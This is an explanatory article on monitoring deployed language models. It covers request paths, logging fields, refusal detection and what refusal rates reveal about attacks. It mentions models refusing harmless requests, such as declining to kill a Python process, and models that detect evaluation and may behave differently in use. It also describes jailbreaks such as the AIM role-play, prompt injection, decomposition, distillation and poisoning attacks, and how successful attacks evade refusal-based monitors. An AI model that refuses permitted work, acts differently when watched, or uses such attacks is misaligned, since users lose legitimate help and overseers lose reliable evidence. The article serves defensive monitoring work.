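# Monitoring deployed language models for attacks, and rolling back to earlier versions

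## How deployed language models are served and attacked

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text and then writes text in answer to requests. The companies that run these models, among them OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), monitor how people use them, because some people use them for fraud, hacking and other things the companies forbid. The companies also keep earlier versions of their models so that they can roll back if a new one turns out badly. In a rollback, the company returns all traffic, or a whole product, from the new version to an earlier one.

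Usually, one company, the provider, runs the model and sells access to it, and another, the deployer, uses that access to build a product, such as a tutoring app or a customer service assistant. The deployer's software sends requests to the model through an application programming interface (API). Some companies do both, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

### The path of a request

Suppose an online shop has built an assistant that answers customers' questions and can look up their orders. When a customer types a question, the shop's own application receives it first and can filter it before it reaches the model. OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, a guide for developers, recommends that deployers make users log in, limit how much text users can enter, and try to break their own product. OpenAI also offers a free moderation service that scores text for unsafe content.

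The application then assembles a single request to send to the provider, and the customer's question may be a small part of it. The request begins with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the deployer (such as "answer only questions about orders") that the customer normally doesn't see. The application also includes the earlier turns of the conversation and a list of tools the model may use, such as the order lookup.

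The provider runs the request through an input check, typically a classifier. Anthropic describes such a classifier as a separate AI system that detects potential misuse and stops the main model from responding. An input classifier reads only the prompt, before the model writes anything. If the prompt passes, it goes to the model, which the provider has trained to decline some requests as a further defence.

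To use a tool, the model writes a tool call instead of an answer. The shop's application runs the lookup, appends the result to the conversation and sends the longer text back to the model. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, describe an AI agent as essentially a language model run in this kind of loop. One customer question can therefore require many calls to the model, and the accumulated text comes from the deployer, the customer, and whoever wrote the emails or web pages that the tools bring in.

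Output checks come last. An output classifier reads the answer, often while the model is still producing it. The paper *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) proposes an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt, because an answer in coded language or metaphor can look harmless without the question. A user can also scatter a forbidden request in fragments across the prompt, so that the attack becomes detectable only when the model begins to put the fragments together in its reply.

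*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) also lists defenses that rewrite the prompt before the model receives it, steer the model while it generates, or have a second model revise the answer. Providers respond differently when a check flags something. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company may hold back the answer to a user it considers suspicious while it runs additional checks, and if those fail, the user receives no text. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, hands flagged requests to a less capable model. If no check flags anything, the answer goes back to the shop's application, which can run its own filter before the customer reads it.

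All of these checks run while the customer waits. Offline monitoring is slower and examines stored requests afterwards. Anthropic counts it as a separate safety layer, alongside classifiers, safety training and controls on who gets access.

### What the provider and the deployer can see

The provider handles the text of every request it receives, from all its customers, along with its classifiers' scores. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. But the provider usually can't tell which person sent a request. When a shop deploys a model, for example, thousands of its customers may share the shop's one account. OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that deployers attach a safety identifier to each request, a scrambled form of the username that stays the same over time. This lets OpenAI block one abuser without blocking the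 shop's other customers, though it warns that a blocked user may open a new account with the deployer. The provider also knows little about how its model's answers are used, such as whether anyone sent an email the model drafted.

A deployer, such as a shop, knows who logged in, how they paid, and what they did before and after the conversation, but it sees only its own traffic. Someone who tries the same attack on twenty shops will look like one odd customer to each of them.

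Privacy agreements further limit what the provider can see. Many businesses buy access under zero data retention, which means the provider discards prompts and answers once it has processed them. Classifiers still check each interaction but can't compare it with earlier ones. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) concedes that harmful intentions often become clear only across several interactions. Anthropic had acted on the same reasoning in June 2026, when it made 30-day retention a condition of using its strongest models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that a single one works. A provider might dismiss any one of these as an oddity, but can easily recognize the attack if it has kept the whole series.

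Banks, hospitals and other regulated customers found retention hard to accept. Both companies then designed a compromise in which automated systems look for patterns across stored requests that the provider's staff cannot read. In OpenAI's version, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI learns only its category and severity. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes storing requests in the customer's cloud account and sending flags straight to the customer's security team. The compromise restores detection across requests, but it shifts much of the investigation to the customer, who may have less practice at it.

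Some deployers reach Claude through a third company's cloud platform, such as Amazon Bedrock. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the cloud company then processes the data, and any retained data stays in its environment.

In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) based on three workshops and 87 papers, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) treat this split as an industry-wide gap. They cite a finding that developers do not know how people use their model unless a deployer monitors that use and reports it to them. Deployers often cannot do so because the logs contain personal data that they cannot legally share without consent.

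### The attacks that monitoring looks for

In a jailbreak, the attacker is a user who words a prompt so that the system does something its safeguards should have blocked. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one specific behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a whole class of behaviours. Monitoring for jailbreaks is difficult because forbidden and legitimate requests can be identically worded. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which might come from a programmer who wants to repair the code or from someone who wants to break in.

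In a prompt injection, an attacker hides a malicious instruction in material that the model reads during its task. If the shop's assistant reads product reviews, an attacker can plant an instruction in a review, and the model may follow it as though the customer had given it. The user has done nothing wrong and is often the victim, so a monitor that checks only what users type will miss the attack.

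A decomposition attack splits a harmful task into harmless-looking parts. Pramod and colleagues define it as a sequence of requests *q*₁ to *q*ₖ that together accomplish a user's harmful goal *h*, though no single request does. In the harmful examples they worked from, *k* ranges from three to thirteen, with a median of seven. A filter that reads one message at a time therefore has nothing to catch. An attacker can make detection even harder by mixing in unrelated requests or spreading the parts over several accounts.

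Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It becomes an attack when somebody sends bulk requests to a provider's model, against the provider's wishes, to copy its abilities into a competing model. Anthropic says it has identified large-scale attempts to do this to Claude, and it worries partly that the copy would lack the safeguards. The individual requests can be innocent, but providers can recognize the attack by their number and pattern.

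The last kind of attack changes the model itself. An attacker can poison the training data by planting text where the developer will collect it. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) found that poisoning 0.001% of the training data was enough to make models produce gibberish whenever a certain trigger appeared, and that the effect survived later safety training. Another version of the attack needed no trigger and biased the models towards a chosen product when users asked for a comparison.

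Attackers can also exploit feedback, because many chat products let users vote answers up or down and the provider may train on the votes. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, showed that one user with no special access can change a model for everyone this way. A model's answers vary by chance, so the attacker keeps prompting the model until it produces the desired falsehood, then upvotes that answer. After training on such votes, the models in their experiments had learned invented facts, false financial news and a tendency to write insecure code. The attack works only if the provider trains on what users send. OpenAI does not train on API data unless the customer opts in, which should prevent the attack for much business traffic.

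A monitor that searches for suspicious prompts is also more likely to miss poisoning than the other attacks, because a poisoned model may misbehave in response to ordinary questions.

### How to score a monitor

A monitor is a system, separate from the model's own training, that scores traffic for misuse. Someone has to choose a threshold, and the monitor flags anything that scores above it. Each result is a true positive, a false positive, a true negative or a false negative.

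| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | True positive: a caught attack | False negative: a missed attack |
| **Harmless** | False positive: a false alarm | True negative: rightly left alone |

Recall is the share of real attacks that the monitor flags, so it uses only the top row. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the monitor flags, so it uses only the bottom row. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real attacks, so it uses only the left-hand column. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms.

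Anthropic said openly that it set Fable 5's classifiers to trigger on many requests it knew were probably harmless, and it called this extra coverage a safety margin. At launch, it reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes both justified and unjustified triggers, so it is not a false positive rate.

Pramod and colleagues assume that a deployer can stop or investigate only a small fraction of harmless traffic, so they report recall with the false positive rate held below 10%. That limit is still high for a busy product. At a 10% rate, a million harmless conversations a day would produce 100,000 false alarms. They also point out that misuse, though common in benchmarks, is rare in the real world. This matters most for precision, which falls as attacks become rarer even if recall and the false positive rate stay the same.

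Nobody knows how many attacks the monitor missed in live traffic. Operators measure recall on test data, where the attacks are labeled, and hope it will be similar in live traffic.

### Why testing before release is not enough

Before releasing Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, Anthropic paid outsiders to attack its safeguards. They found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief trial. On June 12, the US government placed export controls on the model after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed the safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic suspended access for everyone and restored it on July 1.

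The seriousness of the bypass is debatable. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and it regarded the behaviour as a borderline case. The earlier testers had looked for universal jailbreaks, and this one was narrow, so they had not exactly been wrong. But the bypass became known only after release. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding work more often.

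Rao and colleagues give more general reasons. Tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings, a model can respond differently to the same input on different occasions, and some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in use. After release, users find purposes that nobody planned for, and attackers learn from the requests that a classifier blocks. The product also changes, and participants in the NIST workshops said they had trouble keeping up with vendors' rapid releases and making sure they could monitor each new feature. If the shop tested its assistant when it could only look up orders, the shop can infer fairly little from the results about how the assistant will behave once it can also send email.

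Detecting an attack and deciding what, if anything, to revert are separate problems, and restoring an older model is only one possible response. Anthropic addressed the Fable 5 bypass with a new classifier. If an attacker abuses the shop's new email tool through injected instructions, the shop would probably do better to withdraw the tool than to change the model. Returning to an earlier version makes more sense when feedback has been poisoned, provided that someone can tell which version came before the poisoning. If the poison was in the original training data, every later version built on that data may carry it.

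## What is logged for each request, and what counts as a refusal

After an attack, a company has to decide whether to revert the model, the system prompt or a tool. It can only do this well if it recorded which model, system prompt and tools handled each request. It also needs to know which requests the system refused. Refusals are hard to identify because providers report them in several ways, and when the model writes a refusal as text, logging software records it like any other answer.

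### The request record

OpenTelemetry is a common way to log requests. It is an open project that sets shared names for what software records about its own operation. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation, such as a call to a model, with start and end times. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists the fields for a model call, and its *Gen AI* adds others. The table matches these fields to what someone investigating an attack would want to know.

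| What to record | OpenTelemetry field |
|---|---|
| Time | Start and end of the span |
| User, under a pseudonym | None in the generative AI list |
| Conversation | `gen_ai.conversation.id` |
| Model requested | `gen_ai.request.model` |
| Model that answered | `gen_ai.response.model` |
| System prompt version | No exact match; `gen_ai.prompt.name` and `gen_ai.agent.version` come closest |
| Token counts | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` |
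| Tool calls | `gen_ai.tool.name`, `gen_ai.tool.call.id` |
| Classifier scores | `gen_ai.evaluation.name`, `gen_ai.evaluation.score.value` |
| Finish reason | `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons` |
| Error | `error.type` |

Tokens are the pieces of text, often shorter than a word, that a model reads and writes. The finish reason is the provider's code for why the model stopped writing, for example because it had finished or reached a length limit.

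The log needs separate fields for the model requested and the model that responded, because they often differ. In OpenTelemetry's example, the software requests `gpt-4` and gets a response from `gpt-4-0613`. The first name is an alias, which the provider can point at a newer model at any time. The second is a snapshot, a version with a fixed name whose weights the provider does not intend to change. If a deployer logs only the alias, it can't tell later whether the provider changed the model when the trouble started.

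The system prompt version is easy to leave out of the log, but a deployer probably changes its prompt more often than its model. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, describes a class of refusals that usually arise because an instruction, which can be in the system prompt or a tool description, asks the model to write its private reasoning into the answer. If a deployer adds such an instruction, innocent users will start getting refusals the same day. Without the prompt version in the log, the deployer could mistake these refusals for a wave of attacks or a fault in the model.

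The deployer has to fill some gaps itself. To identify the user, it can log the scrambled username that OpenAI recommends sending with each request. Classifier scores are harder to log because Claude's API reports the policy area behind a refusal but no score. The deployer can therefore log scores only from its own filters, in fields that OpenTelemetry designed for grading answers on qualities such as relevance.

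The names may still change. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved these conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by August 21.

### How a refusal appears in the record

A refusal here means any outcome in which the system declines a request on policy grounds. Sometimes the model itself declines in words. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* classes this as a standard text response, so it has the same finish reason as an ordinary answer, and finding it requires examining the text.

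When one of Anthropic's classifiers stops an answer, Claude's API sets a field called `stop_reason` to `refusal`. The reply still has HTTP status 200, which means success, rather than an error code in the 400s (a problem with the request) or 500s (a server failure). A second field gives the policy category, which can be `cyber`, `bio`, `frontier_llm` (help with building competing AI models), `reasoning_extraction` or `general_harms`. The category can also be empty, which Anthropic tells developers to treat as a normal value, so software that checks the category instead of the stop reason will miss some refusals.

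The classifier may stop a response before the model has written anything, in which case the content is empty and the output token count is zero. It may also stop a response partway through, and Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial text in that case. A deployer that displays text as it arrives will already have shown the partial text to the user.

OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards produce an error instead. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that if suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, the company may temporarily revoke access to its most cyber-capable models, and requests then fail with the error code `cyber_policy`. For customers with zero data retention, a single suspicious request can also trigger the code. The code therefore doesn't show whether the request itself was suspicious, because a user whose access OpenAI has already revoked will also get it for a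 harmless question. Both cases are refusals on policy grounds, but a deployer should probably label refusals of a suspended user separately. OpenAI uses a different error, `identifier blocked`, for later GPT-5 requests from users it has shut out completely.

An error counts as a refusal here only if a policy was involved. Anthropic's list of refusal types includes status 400 errors for requests that fail its input and copyright checks. An answer blocked over copyright fits the definition, but a request rejected for a missing bracket doesn't.

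A fallback is the handing of a flagged request to another, usually less capable model, as Fable 5 does. The user gets a reply, the finish reason is ordinary, and the status is 200. In Claude's API, the `model` field then names the model that wrote the answer, and a marker in the content shows where one model handed over to the other and for which policy category. Counting the markers misses some turns answered by the second model, because Anthropic may send later turns of the conversation straight to it for about an hour after a fallback. Those turns have no marker because no model declined them. A deployer can find them by comparing the model requested with the model that answered, as long as it knows which differences come only from aliases. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* likewise points developers to the request logs, which show the responding model when OpenAI has rerouted a request.

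A slow answer doesn't count as a refusal, so a response delayed by one of OpenAI's additional checks is a refusal only if OpenAI then withholds the content. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* states that a notice of such a check doesn't by itself mean the user broke a rule.

### What a count of errors misses

Many web service operators monitor the share of requests that end in an HTTP error more closely than any other metric. If a company's coding assistant runs on Claude and handles 1,000 requests an hour, and classifiers stop 30 of them, none of the 30 counts as an error. Refusals also don't count as errors when requests are sent in bulk for later processing, because Anthropic reports a refused item as `succeeded`.

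If the assistant runs on an OpenAI model and the 30 refusals arrive as `cyber_policy` errors, the graph jumps to 3%, as it would if a server had failed. An engineer may then waste time looking for a fault that doesn't exist. Many programs also resend failed requests automatically, so the assistant might repeat the suspicious requests and push the company closer to OpenAI's thresholds.

OpenAI warns that `cyber_policy` can arrive partway through a streamed answer, which the provider sends piece by piece. By then the server has normally already sent a 200 status, so a graph of status codes will not show this refusal either.

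Anthropic recommends logging one event for each refusal and one for each answer that a fallback model supplied, with an alert on the gap between the two counts. For OpenAI, the deployer can store the error code in OpenTelemetry's `error.type` field, which should hold whatever code the provider returned. This distinguishes `cyber_policy` errors from `timeout` errors.

Where a deployer logs responses also affects which refusals it records. *The Refusal Audit*, a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co, describes products in which the model answers but a later filter replaces the answer with a refusal. The model's log then contains no refusal, though the user saw one. A deployer avoids this by recording both what the provider sent and what the user received.

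### Finding refusals in the text

The oldest way to detect refusals is string matching, which searches each answer for phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". It's fast and almost free. Another method is a trained classifier, a smaller model trained on labeled examples of refusals. A third uses a general language model as a judge, which reads the exchange and classifies it according to written instructions.

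*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (Quan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compared all three methods on 200 responses that 32 models gave when asked to design toxins. Two people labeled each response and settled disagreements by discussion. A list of 31 phrases missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly because the models had declined indirectly. Of the responses it flagged, 93% were refusals.

String matching can also raise false alarms. *sudoLLM* (2025) gives the example of a helpful medical answer that begins "I am sorry to hear about the discomfort", which a search for "sorry" counts as a refusal.

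Phrase lists also go out of date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and examined how they declined. OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the figure had fallen to between 0 and 4%. A deployer that counts refusals by searching for apologies would record almost none after upgrading from a 2024 model to a 2026 one, even if the new model declined the same requests.

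Trained classifiers detect refusals better than phrase matching or rules do. In *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), phrase matching found 36% of refusals, while a safety classifier found 84%. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) reports that rules labeled 24.5% of a set of answers as refusals, while a trained classifier labeled 29.5% of the same set as refusals. People then checked 100 answers on which the two methods disagreed, and 98 were refusals.

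*Measuring What Matters* (2025) warns, however, that publicly available refusal classifiers are trained on generic data and may not recognize the way a particular product declines. Long answers can also be a problem. *AfriGuard* (2026) reports that its own detector measured higher refusal rates in African languages than another method did, and suggests this may be partly because its detector could read longer answers without cutting them off.

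Using a model as the judge is the most flexible option and usually the most expensive. Quan and colleagues got their best accuracy from GPT-4o but chose a trained classifier for the main study because about 20,000 GPT-4o judgments would have cost too much. A busy product may produce that many answers in an hour. A judge can also refuse to classify a response. In the study by Li and colleagues, this happened with 0.5% of the responses, presumably because of what they contained.

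*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) also compares labeling methods on responses to XSTest, a set of prompts in which harmless questions resemble harmful ones. The table gives the share of responses on which each method agreed with the human label.

| Study | Responses | String matching | Trained classifier | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quan and colleagues | 200 | 77.5% | 90.0% | 94.0% |
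| *Beyond a Single Direction* | 50 | 68% | 86% | not tested |
| *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* | 401 | 90.0% | 96.3% | not tested |
| Li and colleagues | 100 | not tested | not tested | 95% |

The two annotators in the toxin study gave the same label 90.5% of the time before discussing their labels, so the better automatic methods agree with people about as often as the two annotators agreed with each other.

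These figures can still mislead a deployer, because refusals made up nearly half of the toxin sample and are rare in ordinary traffic. Let ρ be the true refusal rate, *r* the share of real refusals that the detector finds, and *f* the share of ordinary answers that it wrongly calls refusals. The measured rate *m* is then

*m* = ρ*r* + (1 − ρ)*f*.

The trained classifier in the toxin study had *r* = 92.6% and *f* = 12.3%. If 1% of a product's answers are refusals, this classifier would report about 13%. GPT-4o, with *r* = 89.4% and *f* = 1.9%, would report 2.8%. An operator who knows *r* and *f* can calculate the true rate from the reported rate *m*, using ρ = (*m* − *f*)/(*r* − *f*), but when refusals are rare, a small error in *f* causes a large relative error in ρ. Replies about missing parcels are probably easier to classify than replies to requests for toxins, so *f* should be lower in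 a shop, but the shop would have to measure it on its own traffic.

### Hard cases

*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) gave its annotators a sensible rule. A response is a refusal if the assistant declines, openly or implicitly, to carry out the central request. It isn't a refusal if the assistant attempts the task, even with warnings, or reports that the task is impossible. The exception for impossible tasks fits a policy-based definition of refusal, because a response like "I can't see your order" describes a missing tool. The three annotators still disagreed on some responses. A panel of three automatic judges disagreed with the human majority on 5 of 50 responses, each time because the panel counted a response as a refusal and most of the annotators did not.

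Annotators often disagree about whether a partly helpful answer counts as a refusal. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), they agreed on 97% of refusals but only 49% of partial refusals. One disputed answer in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, given to someone who wants to get rid of bed bugs, contains a disclaimer that, as an AI, the model can't give specific pest control advice, followed by general information. Labeling such answers only "refused" or "answered" hides the disagreement. It seems better to use a separate label, as Li and colleagues do with "partial compliance", for responses that deliver a recognizable part of what the user asked for.

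Detectors can also mislabel clarifying questions as refusals. When a user asks where to take a friend for dinner and the model asks what food the friend likes, the classifier in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* labels the reply a refusal. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) classifies requests for clarification as ambiguous. Under the definition used here, they are not refusals, because no policy prevents the model from answering.

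**A safe alternative.** A model asked for a threatening letter might write a firm but polite one instead. This counts as a refusal because the model declined the original request, even if the user is satisfied. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* also counts answers as refusals if they stay on a harmful topic but leave out the usable details. Li and colleagues found that 39% of refusals included real help with something safer, though this figure is rough because their judge matched the human label on this feature only 83% of the time. Some models substitute a safer answer without saying so, and string matching misses these refusals. Others announce a refusal and then do the task anyway. Li and colleagues therefore label each response by what it provides, whether or not it announces a refusal.

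**A refusal triggered by a retrieved file.** Suppose a programmer asks an assistant to summarize a bug report, the report contains working attack code, and a classifier stops the answer. This counts as a refusal, but the programmer did nothing suspicious. Counting it against the programmer's account would be unfair, and an attacker could exploit that practice by planting files that make an assistant useless to other people. OpenTelemetry has an optional field for retrieved documents, and its example holds only an identifier and a relevance score for each one. That would be enough for a deployer to notice that forty refusals on the same day all involved one document.

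When a request is refused and a retry succeeds, the first attempt still counts as a refusal, even though the session ended with an answer. Customers often rephrase a clumsy question that triggered a filter, but an attacker who finds wording that works produces the same log pattern. Reviewers need both prompts to tell these cases apart, so the deployer should keep both attempts and link them through the conversation identifier.

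### False refusals

A false refusal is a refusal of a request that the policy allows. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes an older Llama model that was asked how to kill a Python process (stop a running program) and declined to help harm "any living being, including a Python process".

The study tested 21 open-weight models, which refused between 0.26% and 40.7% of the prompts in OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that sound unsafe. A model's average can conceal higher refusal rates for prompts about particular groups. On a different test set, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. A similar model refused a message from somebody who was proud to be Jewish.

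Studies differ on whether safer models necessarily refuse more harmless prompts. The Refusal Audit cites the original OR-Bench paper, which found a correlation of 0.89 across 32 models between safety and false refusals. Models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* found a correlation of only −0.03 between false refusals and harmful answers. The two results don't strictly conflict, because they come from different models and different measures. In the newer study, Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both counts, while Airavata refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still gave harmful answers to 11.7% of toxic ones, which shows that refusing often isn't enough to make a model safe.

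To find false refusals in live traffic, people have to read refused requests and compare them with the policy. The provider's refusal category is a rough guide to where to look. When a refusal arrives before any output, Anthropic charges for it only in the `bio`, `frontier_llm` and `reasoning_extraction` categories, because it had measured few false positives in them as of September 2026. It doesn't charge for `cyber` or `general_harms`, so a deployer with limited time might reasonably start there. OpenAI also acknowledges that its cybersecurity safeguards occasionally flag legitimate research. As a less laborious supplement, tianpan.co suggests testing every new release on a fixed set of 200 to 500 prompts that the product should never refuse.

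### Counting per request, per session and per user

The refusal rate is the number of refusals divided by the number of requests, over a stated period and a stated group of users. Companies also publish figures per session, as Anthropic did for Fable 5, or count affected users. The choice of measure makes a large difference to the result, as the following invented example shows for one morning at the coding assistant, which now uses both providers.

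| Request | User | Session | Provider's signal | What the user received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u1 | A | `end_turn` | An answer |
| 2 | u1 | A | `end_turn` | An answer |
| 3 | u2 | B | `refusal`, `cyber` | Nothing |
| 4 | u2 | B | `refusal`, `cyber` | Nothing |
| 5 | u2 | B | `refusal`, `cyber` | Nothing |
| 6 | u2 | B | `end_turn` | A text that declines |
| 7 | u2 | B | `end_turn` | An answer, after rewording |
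| 8 | u3 | C | Error `cyber_policy` | An error message |
| 9 | u1 | D | `end_turn` | An answer |
| 10 | u1 | E | `end_turn`, with a fallback marker | An answer from another model |

The system refused requests 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8, so the refusal rate per request is 5 in 10, or 50%. Two of the five sessions contained a refusal, so the rate per session is 40%. Two of the three users received one, so the rate per user is 67%. If the company counts only sessions that ended without an answer, only session C counts and the rate per session is 20%.

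A company that also counts the fallback as a refusal gets a refusal rate of 60% per request, 60% per session and 100% per user. One that counts only errors gets 10% per request, and one that counts errors and Claude's stop reason but never examines the text gets 40%. These rates are all calculated correctly, but a reader who doesn't know the counting rule can't compare them with anyone else's.

The rate per request is the easiest to inflate. Anthropic warns that after a classifier refusal, refusals will continue unless the developer removes or rephrases the flagged turn. Requests 4 and 5 might be harmless follow-ups that the system refused only because request 3 was still in the conversation. An agent can also generate several refusals in a single turn, since the helper models it calls may each trigger the classifier. Counting by session removes most of this repetition, but it treats someone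 who tried fifty attacks in one session the same as someone who asked one question that happened to be refused. For attack monitoring, it seems best to store every request and calculate all three rates from the same records.

### What it costs to keep the text, and what is lost without it

OpenTelemetry now leaves message text out of the record unless someone chooses to include it. It says this is because prompts and answers are often sensitive and large, storing them is expensive, regulations may apply, and a company may need to give different people access to operational data and to user data. System prompts, tool call details and retrieved documents are optional for similar reasons. An older version, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, let software capture prompts as long as users could switch this off.

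Someone who steals the log, or a curious employee, may be able to identify users even if the user field contains only a pseudonym. People type their names, addresses and symptoms into chat windows, and the pseudonym links all of a person's conversations.

For products in live use, where the volume or sensitivity of the text is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends that the company keep the text in a separate store and put only a reference to it in the span. An engineer investigating slow answers can then see times and token counts without opening anyone's conversation, while a smaller group with permission can read the text. This limits who can see the conversations, but the company still stores them.

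A company that keeps no text still has the stop reasons, policy categories, error codes, model names and token counts. It loses the refusals that the model wrote in words, unless it runs a detector on each answer before discarding it and stores the label. The detector's mistakes are then permanent. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* found real refusals that its rules had missed only because it had kept the answers. The company also can't judge whether a past refusal was false. And if someone publishes a new jailbreak in June, the company can't search May's traffic to see who was already using it.

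A hash preserves a little more. It is a short code calculated from a text, and the same text always produces the same code. Anthropic uses one to track which conversations have fallen back to another model without storing the messages for this purpose. Hashes can reveal that somebody sent an identical prompt a thousand times. But with ordinary hashes, changing one character produces an entirely different code, so they won't reveal an attacker who varies the wording slightly each time.

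Some companies may prefer to keep only the text of refused and flagged requests, and only for a few weeks. That exposes far fewer people and is enough for reviewing false refusals. It's much less useful for finding successful attacks, because most of those will be among the unflagged requests.

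## What a change in the refusal rate shows

Suppose the coding assistant's refusal rate rises from 1% to 1.2% in a week. On many safety dashboards, tianpan.co complains, this counts as good news, on the assumption that every refusal prevents some harm. Security companies are more likely to treat it as a warning. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Attackers send requests that the system refuses.
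2. More attacks therefore produce more refusals.
3. So a rise in refusals is a sign of an attack.

Tenable (2026), a security company, called refusals a "high-fidelity early warning signal" when it announced a product that detects them. Security Arsenal, a security blog, recommends an alert when one account or network address receives repeated refusals within a short time, which it takes as a sign of trial and error. In an older proposal from the security company Elastic, *Embedding Security in LLM Workflows*, Ayenson wrote a rule that raises an alert when two or more exchanges in a day match set phrases, such as an apology for being unable to assist. Ayenson called the simplest version of the rule "very brittle" and suggested counting by user.

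These claims are opinions rather than measurements, and most come from companies that sell detection. Tenable did test models with thousands of risky prompts that it expected them to refuse. Such a test can show how models refuse attacks, but not how many of the refusals in ordinary traffic come from attackers.

If the system refuses 1% of harmless requests, someone who makes ten such requests a day has about a 0.4% chance each day of two or more refusals, enough to trigger an alert under Ayenson's threshold. A product with 100,000 such users would raise about 430 false alerts a day.

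### Whether attackers provoke refusals

Models usually refuse people who ask outright for something forbidden. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, put 100 sensitive questions to the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which directly answered 21 of them. It answered 78 when the same questions were wrapped in AIM, a popular jailbreak that tells the model to play an amoral chatbot in a story. The March version of GPT-3.5 went from answering 2 to answering all 100, so an attacker using AIM with these questions would have caused no refusals.

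Those models are old, and GPT-4's June version already resisted AIM better, answering 31 of the questions. But with any model, a jailbreak that works produces no refusal, so the refusals come from the attempts that fail. Decomposition and distillation attacks may never cause a refusal, because each request looks harmless on its own.

The first step of the argument therefore holds for attackers still looking for a way in, but much less for those who have found one.

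### How far an attack moves the overall rate

Let *a* be the attack share (the fraction of all requests that come from attackers), *f* the refusal rate of harmless traffic and *q* the refusal rate of attack traffic. These letters have new meanings here, separate from those in the formula for refusal detectors. The overall refusal rate *r* is

*r* = (1 − *a*)*f* + *aq*.

If *f* = 1%, *q* = 60% and attackers send 0.1% of requests, the overall refusal rate is 1.059%. If attackers triple their activity to 0.3% of requests, the rate rises to only 1.177%, and the operators of a small product might not notice the change among ordinary fluctuations.

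Suppose the attackers then find a wording that works, and *q* drops to 5% while they still send 0.3% of requests. The overall rate falls to 1.012%, which is lower than before the attacks tripled. Anyone watching only the overall rate would conclude that the attack had ended, when it had started to succeed.

Rearranging the formula gives *r* = *f* + *a*(*q* − *f*), so attackers change the overall refusal rate by *a*(*q* − *f*) from what it would be without them. They don't change it if the system refuses them as often as it refuses everyone else, and they lower it if the system refuses them less often, as with AIM on GPT-3.5.

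The same figures can be used to roughly test Tenable's "high-fidelity" claim. The share of refusals that come from attackers is *aq*/*r*, which is the precision of an alarm that treats every refusal as an attack. This share is 5.7% when *a* = 0.1% and 15.3% when *a* = 0.3%, and it falls to 1.5% once the attack succeeds. A refusal alone is therefore weak evidence of an attack. Tenable says it combines refusals with other evidence about users' inputs and agents' actions, which should be more precise.

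An operator cannot calculate *a* from *r* without knowing *f* and *q*, and normally knows neither. The rise from 1.059% to 1.177% could equally come from harmless traffic, with no change in the attacks, if *f* rose from 1% to about 1.12%, which is one extra refusal in every 850 or so harmless requests.

### Refusals per user

It makes sense to count refusals per user, because attackers may be a tiny part of all traffic and still have most of their own requests refused. If each request independently has a 1% chance of refusal, the chance that a user who makes ten requests has at least six refused is about 2 in 10 billion. Even a product with a hundred million users would almost never see this happen by chance.

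But a security professional who asks about vulnerabilities all day might have a base rate of 20% rather than 1%, and then the probability of at least six refusals in ten requests is about 0.6%. Suppose an invented product has 100,000 users who each make ten requests. Ten are attackers with *q* = 60%, 1,000 are security professionals with a 20% base rate, and the rest have a 1% base rate. A rule that flags users with six or more refusals would catch about six of the attackers, about six of the professionals, and practically nobody else.

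This works far better than the overall refusal rate, which the ten attackers would raise by less than 0.01 percentage points. But half of the flagged accounts belong to professionals doing their jobs. Raising the threshold to eight refusals would clear nearly all of these professionals, but the rule would then catch only one or two of the attackers. If the attackers find a wording that lowers *q* to 5%, the rule will catch almost none of them at either threshold.

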